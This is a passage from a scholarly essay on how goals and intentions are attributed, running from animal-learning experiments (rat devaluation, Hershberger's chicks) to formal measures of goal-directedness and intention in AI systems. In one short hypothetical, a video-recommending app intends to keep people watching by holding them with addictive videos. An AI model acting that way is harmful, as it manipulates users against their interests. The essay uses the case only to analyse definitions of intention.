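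This doesn't show that either view is wrong about intention. When Knobe asked in a later experiment whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, only a minority said yes. This fits Bratman's distinction between what people do intentionally and what they intend. Knobe himself warned that ordinary language doesn't settle the question. Even if everyone called the harm intentional, philosophers might have good reasons to say that it wasn't.

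To help clarify what participants mean by calling the harm intentional, researchers could ask whether the chairman would object if engineers found an equally easy way to make the same profit without harming the environment. Participants who think he was aiming at the harm should expect him to object. Those who call the harm intentional but expect him to accept the change are probably just holding him responsible for it, without thinking it was his aim. If most people answered this way, the Knobe effect would reflect how people hold one another to account, and it would not support the claim that the man with the garage intended to destroy the car.

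## Whether behaviour can show that a goal is being pursued

Researchers can ask people whether they wanted a result or merely put up with it, though people may lie or not know. With a rat, researchers have only its behaviour, and any one piece of behaviour fits several explanations. A rat that runs down a dark passage may want the food at the far end, or may just want to get out of the light. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) points out that researchers can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if they know what it thinks, and vice versa. He had argued in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) that nobody can interpret a one-off episode, so researchers have to study what an animal does across a class of situations.

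### Two criteria

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way of choosing those situations. They would explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments showed that the animal acted because it believed the action would produce a certain result and wanted that result. Their two criteria are that the behaviour depends on what the animal has learnt about the action's result, and that it depends on how much the animal values that result now. A woman who feeds coins into a vending machine for chocolate meets both criteria, because she would stop if she learnt that the machine was empty or if chocolate had begun to make her ill.

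Five years later, in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) explained why they wanted such a strict standard. People see beliefs and desires so readily that they are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light that way. Heyes and Dickinson thought that nobody could credibly claim that animals really have beliefs and desires without specifying when that explanation would be unacceptable.

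### Rats with two foods

Experimenters usually apply the criterion about value through outcome devaluation, in which they make a result worthless to an animal and watch whether the animal still does what used to produce it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two early successes with this method. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, either sugar or grain pellets, and gave them the other kind regardless of whether they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other.

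The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. For one group this was the food they had worked for, and for the other it was the free food. The experimenters then put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the rats that refused the food they had worked for pressed less than those that refused the free food.

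Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The strength of their aversions can't explain it either, because later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Withholding food during the test also mattered, because if the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat could have learnt on the spot that pressing now brought something nasty. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet that disgusted it. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learnt at different times: that pressing produced these pellets, and that these pellets were no longer worth having.

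Dickinson and other colleagues showed in 1996 that rats can learn which movement produces which food. They gave rats a single pole to push, one way for one food and the other way for another. When one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. In the lever experiment, the sight of the lever might have reminded the rats of the pellets and made them feel sick, which would put them off pressing even if they didn't know what pressing did. That can't explain the pole result, because the same pole should have reminded the rats of both foods equally.

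Rats that keep pressing are harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher trains hungry rats to press for a sugar solution, then makes them thirsty, and they press as before. Heyes and Dickinson explain why this wouldn't show that desire plays no part in the pressing, even if the researcher expected thirst to change how much the rats want the solution. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson had found that such a switch changes what rats do only if they have already had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A rat apparently has to discover what something is worth to it in a new state before that value can affect its behaviour.

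### Habits

Rats can also keep pressing a lever after they stop wanting the food it delivers. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After he devalued the food, the rats with less practice pressed less, but those with more practice went on pressing much as before. Psychologists call this well-practised behaviour a habit, which *Reinforcer Predictability and Stimulus Salience Promote Discriminated Habit Learning* (Thrailkill, Michaud and Bouton, 2021) describes as behaviour triggered by things in the surroundings. Many of these psychologists reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that meets both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. On a broader use of the term, a habit can also be goal-directed, since a rat that presses from habit may still get round an obstacle to reach the lever.

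The amount of practice isn't the only thing that matters. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, note that the earliest devaluation experiments with rats pressing levers all failed, and that all of them had used an interval schedule, on which food becomes available only after some time has passed, much as a flower refills with nectar. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which each press has the same chance of producing food however long the rat has waited. If a rat presses *B* times a minute and each press has a probability *n* of producing a pellet, it earns

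*Y* = *nB*

pellets a minute, so it doubles its income by pressing twice as fast. For an interval schedule, a widely accepted formula is

*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*),

where *t* is the average time in minutes before the next pellet becomes available and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. As *B* rises, *Y* levels off at 1/*t*. If *t* is one minute, even a frantic rat earns no more than about one pellet a minute.

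In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched rats on ratio and interval schedules so that each press was equally likely to produce food. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule, and the result was the same when the experimenters instead matched the number of pellets earned per minute. Perez and Dickinson conclude that rats learn what pressing does by experiencing how their rates of pressing and reward rise and fall together. This could also explain the effect of long practice. A rat that has settled into fast, steady pressing rarely experiences what happens when it stops, so it has little to keep the connection between pressing and food in its memory. Rats that choose between two levers on interval schedules remain sensitive to devaluation, which fits the theory because they leave one lever alone while working on the other.

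Researchers have had trouble producing the same effect of practice in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for one day cut back. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people insensitive to a reward's value. A preregistered study by four laboratories, published in 2022, also found no overall effect of the amount of training. The researchers did see signs that practice led to habits in people under little stress, but they hadn't planned that analysis, so it needs repeating.

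People surely have habits, but the experiments may give them too much time to think. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing particular keys in response to symbols, then changed which keys were correct. Well-practised people pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond very quickly. A habit can therefore go undetected in an ordinary devaluation test, because a person who stops to think can override it.

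### Chicks that chased their food away

Heyes and Dickinson's other criterion concerns what the animal has learnt about the result of its action. An experimenter can apply it by changing that result. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, did this with forty hungry cockerel chicks, four days old when he began training them. A motor moved a food cup along a narrow runway whenever the chick moved. For twenty of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If the cup starts a distance *g* ahead and the chick walks a distance *x* towards it, the gap becomes *g* + 2*x* − *x*, or *g* + *x*, so each step towards the food puts it one step further away. If the chick instead walks a distance *g* in the opposite direction, the cup catches up with it from behind.

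For the other twenty chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking twice the usual distance. This comparison tests whether the chicks would have failed to reach any moving cup. For half the chicks in each group, everything they could see moved with the cup.

Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. The chicks that only had to walk further reached the food on 94 per cent of trials when all their surroundings moved, and on 99 per cent when only the cup moved. The chicks that had to walk away from the food reached it on 22 and 35 per cent of trials in the same two conditions. These chicks weren't weak or slow. Some ran so fast that they fell over, and once Hershberger switched the motor off, they reached the food almost every time.

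When only the cup moved, the chicks that had to walk away from it improved at first and then got worse. They had learnt to go to glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them, but they began turning towards the cup too early, which drove it away. One chick in the moving surroundings did better by stepping sideways with his head up, apparently watching for the tape above the cup, and lowering his head to eat when he was level with it. He succeeded on 54 of his last 60 trials, but if he lowered his head at the wrong moment, he chased the cup like the others.

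Hershberger took the results to support a feedback account, in which the chick aims to see the food get larger and its legs respond automatically to any difference between that aim and what it sees. This normally brings the chick to the food, but the apparatus made each correction increase the error. On this account, the chicks were pursuing a goal throughout. Heyes and Dickinson draw a different lesson, because the chicks kept approaching the cup even though doing so moved the food away.

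Both conclusions are reasonable. By the broad standard of persistence, a chick that runs after a retreating cup for a minute is certainly pursuing a goal. It seems to lack a belief about how its walking affects the cup that it can revise when the effect changes. But requiring an agent to adjust its behaviour in this way can be too strict a test. Someone learning to reverse a car with a trailer may know that she has to turn the wheel the opposite way from usual, yet keep turning it the way that works without a trailer. She still wants to park and knows where she wants the trailer to go.

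### Allen and Bekoff's objections

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can show that an animal lacks a belief or a desire, because a scientist can always keep the hypothesis that it has one by changing another assumption, such as what the animal noticed. They also thought that Heyes and Dickinson paid too little attention to how animals evolved and how they live in the wild. Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never relied on one decisive experiment, as the case of the thirsty rats shows. They worried that appeals to evolution would protect claims about animals' beliefs from any evidence.

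The two sides disagree more sharply about the chicks. Allen and Bekoff suggest that the chicks might reasonably have gone on believing that approaching food leads to food, since they got to eat on about 30 per cent of trials. Heyes and Dickinson answer with a pigeon that had learnt to expect food after a visual signal. It pecked at the signal, as pigeons do, but the experimenters made each peck cancel the food. The signal then stopped predicting food, and the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped pecking, the food came back, and the bird began to peck again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Heyes and Dickinson call this irrational, because getting food by not pecking led the bird to resume pecking.

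One pigeon isn't much evidence, and a larger experiment had a different result. In *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective*, Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006) kept twelve pigeons on a similar arrangement for 17 to 27 sessions, and the birds almost stopped pecking, averaging 1.3 pecks a minute. If pigeons simply peck at whatever predicts food, they should have started again as soon as the signal became reliable. Their restraint suggests that they learnt something about what pecking did, although they may have pecked at something nearby instead. So not all pigeons show the endless cycle that Heyes and Dickinson describe, and perhaps the chicks would also have learnt in time.

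Allen and Bekoff also argued that an animal's beliefs might show up in behaviour other than the rational pursuit of what it wants. A bee may have a kind of map of its surroundings, for instance, even if its flight fails Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell that such a map is about places *for the bee*, and not only for the biologist, unless the bee can use it in ways that make sense given what it represents. This is a fair question, but the bee may still have beliefs even if we lack evidence of them. The criteria are therefore much better at showing that an animal has a goal than at showing that it doesn't.

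### Finding out whether an extra result is an aim

Experimenters can use the same methods when an animal's behaviour has results beyond its apparent goal. Suppose a dog barks at squirrels through the kitchen window, and its owner gives it a liver biscuit to quieten it. The biscuit may be a welcome by-product of the barking, or the dog may now bark partly to get biscuits.

The owner can test whether the dog barks to get biscuits by making it want them less. On some mornings she lets it eat liver biscuits until it turns away from them, and on others she lets it fill up on cheese. She then waits for a squirrel and gives the dog nothing, however much it barks. If it barks less on the biscuit mornings than on the cheese mornings, it was barking at least partly for biscuits. She needs the cheese mornings for comparison because a dog with a full stomach might be too sleepy to bark at anything. If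 she only stopped giving biscuits and the barking decreased, that would show that the biscuits had been keeping the barking going, but not that the dog barked in order to get them, because habits also fade when nothing rewards them.

If the dog barks just as much on both kinds of morning, the biscuits may be a by-product, or the dog may once have barked for them and now do so from habit. The owner can check how much the dog barked before it had ever received a biscuit. If it barked just as much then, she has no reason to think that it ever barked for biscuits. She can also close the blind. If the dog still goes to the window and barks, but only when somebody is near the biscuit tin, it is probably not barking at squirrels.

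She may also find that the barking drops by about half. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, habit and knowledge of the result add together to produce behaviour, so the same bark can be partly for the biscuit and partly automatic. There may then be no simple answer to whether the biscuit was the dog's aim. These experiments also don't support the idea that an animal intends whatever it regularly brings about. The dog's barking wakes the baby every morning, but if nothing about the baby affects whether the dog barks, waking the baby is a side effect.

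### How readily people see goals

People usually decide that something has a goal without first testing whether it does. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film made by moving cut-out shapes between frames. Two triangles and a circle moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Asked to write down what happened, all but one of the students described the shapes as living things, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

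Babies also seem to see goals in moving shapes. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier, and the small circle sometimes jumped anyway and sometimes went straight across. The babies looked longer at the needless jump, although they had seen the same jump many times and the straight path was new. Babies who had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way didn't show this difference. This suggests the babies expected the circle to take the most direct route open to it. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely argue that one-year-olds do this without attributing beliefs or desires, and that explaining actions by what people think develops later from this simpler ability.

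With robots, researchers mostly use questionnaires. According to Datteri, a typical questionnaire shows people pictures of a robot doing something and asks them to choose between a description that mentions its mental states and one that doesn't. Serena Marchesi and colleagues published a well-known one in 2019, with 34 scenes of a childlike robot called iCub. On average, people leaned slightly towards the mechanical descriptions, but they often accepted the ones that mentioned mental states. Other studies have examined whether a robot's looks or behaviour change how people describe it, or whether people follow its gaze.

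This research is useful in itself, because a pedestrian who expects a driverless car to want to avoid her may step into the road, whether or not the car wants anything. But it is evidence about observers. The students would have described the triangles the same way whether or not the triangles had goals, and we know they had none. If painting a robot made people more likely to say that it wanted to recharge, nobody would conclude that the paint had given it that desire. To find out whether the robot wanted to recharge, an engineer would have to move its charging station or block its way and see what it did. Even Dennett's view gives these surveys little weight, because his test is whether treating something as an agent successfully predicts its behaviour, not how willing people are to treat it as one.

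### Goals and well-tuned habits

A habit usually suits the circumstances in which it formed, so an animal acting from habit in familiar surroundings can look just like one pursuing a goal. Heyes and Dickinson make the same point about behaviour that evolution has fitted to an environment, and conclude that researchers have to test animals where actions no longer have their usual results. But an experimenter can create only some of these situations. If a rat stops pressing a lever for a food that made it ill, this shows that its pressing depended on the food's value in that cage and after that amount of practice. After another month of training, it might press from habit. It's reasonable to generalise from many different tests, but they can't guarantee what an animal will do in a new setting.

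Passing both tests also doesn't show that an animal has a plan or knows why it is acting. A rat that presses a lever because pressing is a way to get sugar solution acts purposively in Butterfill's sense, even if it never considers its reasons. Its pressing doesn't show the kind of advance commitment that Bratman requires for an intention.

Some results are also hard to devalue. An experimenter can make a rat dislike sugar, but she can't make a termite colony stop needing fresh air. She can change the air in the nest, but if the termites built as before, she wouldn't yet know whether they couldn't detect the change or were following a routine it didn't affect.

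Even in people, habit and the pursuit of a goal may look the same until circumstances change. A woman who drives the same route to work every weekday seems to choose each turn to get there. On Saturday she sets off for the shops, which lie in another direction, and finds herself outside the office. Someone who had followed her only from Monday to Friday could not have known that she made those turns from habit.

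## Whether goals and intentions can be measured formally

Someone who had followed the driver from Monday to Friday could at least have compared how well each explanation fitted her turns. Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists have tried to make such comparisons exact, so that they can calculate how goal-directed a system is or which results of its action it intended.

Most formal accounts of goals and intentions use causal models. A causal model lists some variables, such as whether a man lights a fire and whether his neighbour's car burns, and has an arrow from each variable to any other it directly affects. Each variable has a rule that gives its value, or the chances of its possible values, from the variables that point to it. The model can then predict what would happen if somebody intervened to set a variable. To work this out, one deletes the arrows into that variable,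 fixes its value and recalculates the variables that depend on it. For example, the neighbour's car burning is evidence that the man lit a fire, but if somebody else set the car alight, that wouldn't make him light one. To put an agent in the model, one marks a variable as its decision and adds a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent favours it.

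### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to maximise. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow, and let *A* be the probability if it is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

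P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

One test compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. In the first, the triangle was an agent heading for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. In the second, it was a device that chose each move from its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over a hundred million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds were still nearly 100,000 to one that it was an agent, because a device would be unlikely to end up in such a hard-to-reach spot.

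These results depend on which hypotheses the observer allows. One triangle set off for the magenta balloon and then turned back towards the green one. An observer who assumed it had a single goal would have concluded that it was a device, but one who allowed occasional changes of goal would have concluded that it was an agent. The calculation classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but the list of possible goals didn't include staying near a wall. When the triangle made 100 random moves, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, although random guessing would have predicted its moves better than either the device or the agent hypothesis.

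Orseau and his co-authors accept this dependence and call their definition of agency "relative" in their subtitle. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case because "keep the room near twenty degrees" and "if the room is below twenty degrees, heat it" are about equally simple. But a network that turns each Go position straight into a move, without looking ahead, is much easier to describe by saying that it wants to win, so an agent needn't plan under their definition. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that intention doesn't require planning either. It cites the legal theorist R. A. Duff, who requires only that a person wants a result, believes that an act might produce it, and acts because of that belief.

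One difficulty is that every agent is also a kind of device, since "work out the best move and make it" is itself a rule for turning inputs into outputs. If the observer considers every rule a computer could follow and gives more weight to shorter ones, this rule is only a fixed amount longer than the description of the goal. The evidence can therefore favour the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis only up to a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. That helps, but the result then depends on how the observer weighs computing time against length.

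### How much better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. Like Dennett, they attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does, and they measure how much better the prediction is than a random guess.

A utility function alone doesn't predict what an imperfect agent will do, so they build a family of predictions from it. For each level of success that an agent could have, they take the behaviour that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision, the agent chooses an action of expected utility *u* with a probability proportional to e^(β*u*), where β measures how reliably it favours better actions. If β is 0 it chooses at random, if β is very large it almost always takes the best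 action, and if β is negative it favours the worse ones. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q* is a member of the family, *d* is what the system does in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of actions open to it. E averages over what the system actually does, and Σ sums over its decisions. To calculate the measure, one finds the member of the family that best predicts the system, takes the average logarithm of the probability that member assigned to the system's choices, and subtracts the score of a random guess.

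Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has β = log 2, because e^β is then 2, e^(−β) is ½, and 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability it gives the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess scores log ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives each choice the mouse makes a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so its MEG is 0.69.

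A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a large negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and his co-authors defend this result because their score measures how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident, and this mouse is behaving no more randomly than one that always gets the cheese. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. The signed score seems better for judging whether the mouse is trying to get the cheese.

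Doubling every number in the utility function leaves the score unchanged, which is sensible because the units of utility are arbitrary. But longer tasks allow higher scores, so scores from different tasks aren't comparable. A mouse that gets ten such choices right, for example, scores 6.9.

In an experiment on a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score of the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score also depended on the kind of mistake the system made. In a related experiment with the same reward, behaviour that was random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4, probably because the family of predictions assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas random slips are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else.

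The score has a more serious fault when outcomes go beyond the plan. If the man always lights the fire, and the fire always brings him the insurance money and destroys the car, then a wish for the money and a wish to destroy the car both predict his choice perfectly, and both score 0.69. Without the minus sign, a wish to save the car also scores 0.69. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the circumstances observed, and there the money and the ruined car always come together. MacDermott and his co-authors recognise the problem and suggest that changing the circumstances might separate true goals from others that merely accompany them.

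### If the outcome were going to happen anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that does separate the money from the car. They are concerned with the intention with which someone acts, and leave aside intentions for the future. Their simplest definition is that an agent intends to cause an outcome *o* by an action *a* if there is another action *a*′ that would be just as good for the agent, or better, if it were sure to cause *o* too. In terms of expected utility (EU), the condition is

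EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed).

They use the case of the garage fire themselves, but without numbers. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to the man. Losing the garage subtracts 3, the risk of being caught subtracts 1, and being slightly sorry about the car subtracts another 1. Lighting the fire is therefore worth 10 − 3 − 1 − 1 = 5, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. The table shows what leaving it alone would be worth if something else guaranteed one of the outcomes.

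| Guaranteed outcome | Value of not lighting the fire | At least 5? |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the money | 10 | Yes |
| The garage burns down, and the car with it | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 | Yes |
| Only the car is destroyed | −1 | No |

On the narrow view of intention, which lawyers call direct intention, he intends to get the money and to burn the garage, but not to destroy the car. He intends the fire because it is his means of getting the money. If lightning were about to set the garage alight, he could stay indoors and still collect.

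The definition has to change when an agent acts for several reasons. Ward and his co-authors describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so that donating is worth 3 overall. If she were sure to get one benefit anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 2, so she would still donate. By the simple definition, she intends none of the benefits. The paper's second definition counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action at least as good, provided that no smaller part of the set would do so. If she were sure to get any two benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth 4, which is more than donating is worth, so she intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter, which she doesn't care about.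 She doesn't intend to receive it, because adding it to a set of guaranteed benefits makes no difference.

The same test works for a man who has a grudge. If destroying the car is worth 5 to him instead of −1, lighting the fire is worth 11. Guaranteeing the money makes leaving the garage alone worth 10, which isn't enough, and guaranteeing the destruction of the car makes it worth only 5. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 15, so he intends both. If destroying the car is worth only 2 to him, lighting the fire is worth 8. Guaranteeing the money is then enough to stop him, so he welcomes the car's destruction but doesn't intend it. The dividing line is 4, the value he loses in the fire, so he intends to destroy the car only if he would burn down his garage to do it when he already had the money.

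Drawing the line there is reasonable if his only alternative is to leave the garage standing. But suppose he could also light the fire tomorrow, when the car will be elsewhere. For the man with the small grudge, tonight is worth 8 and tomorrow 6. If something else were going to destroy the car, tomorrow would also be worth 8, so relative to waiting a day, he does intend to destroy it. This seems right, since the car is why he acts tonight. Applying the test therefore requires deciding which alternatives count.

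The third definition excludes wanted outcomes that happen by chance. A spy wants enemy submarines to sail into a minefield and signals them to go there. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine enters the minefield at random. The spy wanted this, but it would have happened whatever he did. Under the definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if it belongs to the smallest set of outcomes, in the smallest set of circumstances, that would make another action just as good if they were guaranteed. When the signal fails, guaranteeing the result adds nothing, so the spy doesn't intentionally cause it.

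In another of their cases, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it, and the patient dies. The patient would have died without surgery anyway, so guaranteeing that death doesn't make withholding surgery any better. The robot therefore didn't intend the death. If the patient had survived, the robot would have intended the survival, even though it was unlikely.

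In the other case, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and his co-authors apply the definition to a causal model of what the agent believes. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, and the pedestrian's death doesn't help Louis get what he wants. He therefore didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by running him over.

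This depends on his mistake about who the pedestrian was. Davidson's climber, by contrast, knows that the other man will fall if he loosens his grip, and wants to be rid of him. If the man were going to fall anyway, holding on would be just as good. So if loosening his grip counts as a decision, the definition wrongly implies that he intends the fall. To avoid this, someone has to specify beforehand that his hands slipped without any decision, and the definition provides no way to tell.

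### What they changed, and how to test it on behaviour

The definition develops an earlier one from 2018 by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Under the earlier definition, an agent intends an outcome if it acts to influence a variable, the outcome can happen given what it does, and no other possible value of that variable would be better for it. Ward and colleagues object that this can count an outcome as intended even when the agent can't affect it. They imagine an app that chooses videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the app, though it can't make anyone sleepy. By the earlier definition, the app intends people to "watch" only when they have fallen asleep, and not when it holds their attention with an addictive video. The new definition requires that the agent's decision cause the outcome, at least in the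 agent's own model of the world, so the app intends people to watch when the addictive video holds their attention, and not when they have fallen asleep.

An agent's model of the world is hard to discover, so they also give a version that refers only to behaviour. An experimenter fixes an outcome, so that it happens whatever the agent does, and sees whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, and fixing any less would have made no difference, the agent intended that outcome. The barking dog's owner ran a similar test when she let it fill up on biscuits, but she made the outcome less valuable to the dog instead of guaranteeing it.

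They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best available course after every such change, and prefers its original course only when that is strictly better. Without these assumptions, the behavioural version can miss an intention or find one that isn't there. A rat that presses a lever from habit may keep pressing when food is freely available, and would seem never to have intended to get food. Or suppose a falling tree crushes the neighbour's car before the man can light his fire, and he stays indoors because the street is full of people. He would seem to have intended to destroy the car, because his behaviour changed once its fate was fixed. Even a man who adapted perfectly would have this reason to change his plans, so the experimenter must also make sure that fixing the car's fate affects nothing else he cares about.

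Ward and his co-authors apply the behavioural version to programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and others had placed the coin directly in front of one such program, which kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. A program trained with coins in many places did change course to get them. Ward and his co-authors admit that they couldn't check every combination of outcomes, which the full definition requires. They also tried the method on the language model GPT-4.

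### Mazes without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They mainly criticise MEG, and first consider the maze with the cheese removed. No route then leads to the cheese, so wandering at random is as good as the best strategy. They say that, under MEG, any agent would therefore count as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

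MacDermott and his co-authors can answer this, because they prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function that it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score that any behaviour could get in this maze, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it doesn't undermine the measure, because none of the behaviours gives any evidence of wanting cheese, just as nobody can show a talent for guessing cards that are all the same. The same answer works when Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Both directions have the same expected utility, so supposing that the mouse wants to reach the black hole doesn't help to predict which way it will turn.

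A better objection would be a mouse that searched the empty maze, checking every corner where it had found cheese before, as Scheffler's cat waited at an empty mousehole. Its MEG score for wanting cheese would still be 0. An experimenter could fix this by observing the mouse in mazes that do contain cheese, or by calculating the score in a model of what the mouse believes, as Ward and his co-authors do for intention. Either would work, but both require more than scoring the mouse's behaviour in the actual maze.

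Rajcic and Søgaard also ask exactly what the mouse's goal is. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or simply not to be hungry. Tests can distinguish some of these. If the mouse ignores cheese after a meal of oats, for example, it probably wanted food. But the available tests will always leave some descriptions indistinguishable, and someone has to choose which variables to measure. MacDermott and co-authors agree that this choice matters a great deal. They point out that if the variables include the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score, because one can always suppose that it wants to do exactly what it does.

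The same choice of variables affects what counts as intended. Foot's potholers want to clear the cave entrance, which the fat man is blocking. If his being dead and his being blown out of the way are separate variables, guaranteeing his death would still leave the entrance blocked, so they don't intend his death. If a single variable covers both, they do. The definition gives a precise answer in each case, but it doesn't solve the problem of closeness, because it doesn't determine how finely to divide what happens to him. The formulas also don't determine whether to treat one termite or the whole colony as the agent.

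In the third kind of case, two mice want the same cheese and each takes account of what the other does. The arrows in the causal model form a loop, so the usual way of calculating probabilities no longer works. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first expects of the second. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

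This seems to be a practical difficulty. Mice that move at the same instant can't react to each other's present moves, only to earlier ones or to what they expect, so the arrows in a model with separate variables for each moment can all run forwards in time. An experimenter who wants to score one mouse can also hold the other's way of responding fixed and treat it as part of the maze. A bluff that usually wins the cheese would then count as evidence that the mouse wants it. She would have to repeat the calculation for other opponents, and the score might differ between them, but that wouldn't make the score a matter of opinion.

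The objection about grain is the strongest of these, and it shows that a score describes how well a model fits a system. This doesn't necessarily make the score subjective. The average rent on a street depends on which homes one counts, but once that is settled, the average is fixed. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, and Orseau and MacDermott already describe their results as relative to an observer or to a set of variables. The objection is more damaging to anyone who wants a single number for how goal-directed a system is in general. It also matters more for intention, because most people think that what Louis intended is a fact about him that doesn't depend on how anyone diagrams his decision.

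### Looking inside the network

Researchers who can open up a system may not have to rely on its behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to read goal-directedness from the inside of a neural network. They began with simple artificial worlds and compared ways of producing a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. One can pick a policy at random, or one can choose a reward at random and pick a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They were most interested in sparse rewards, which an agent gets in only a few situations and so has to look ahead to reach. A policy is goal-directed, in their sense, if it is much more likely to come from the second method than from the first. They train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into kinds, to estimate the probability *p* that a given policy came from the second method. When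 both methods are equally common in the training examples, the score is

*G* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

In worlds with ten situations and four possible actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same situation. High-scoring policies tended to keep moving and keep more options open.

They then trained copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, and others on only one token, chosen at random. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity. It could also do this for copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies that got feedback on ten tokens between the two groups. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary.

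The classifier had learned to recognise how a model was trained, which may have little to do with goals. Getting feedback on one random word of a solution is not much like pursuing a distant reward, since the model doesn't have to plan how to reach that word. Less feedback may leave smaller or noisier changes in the network, which a classifier could detect even in models without goals. Xu and Rivera's case would be stronger if their score predicted which models find new ways to reach a result when something blocks the usual one.

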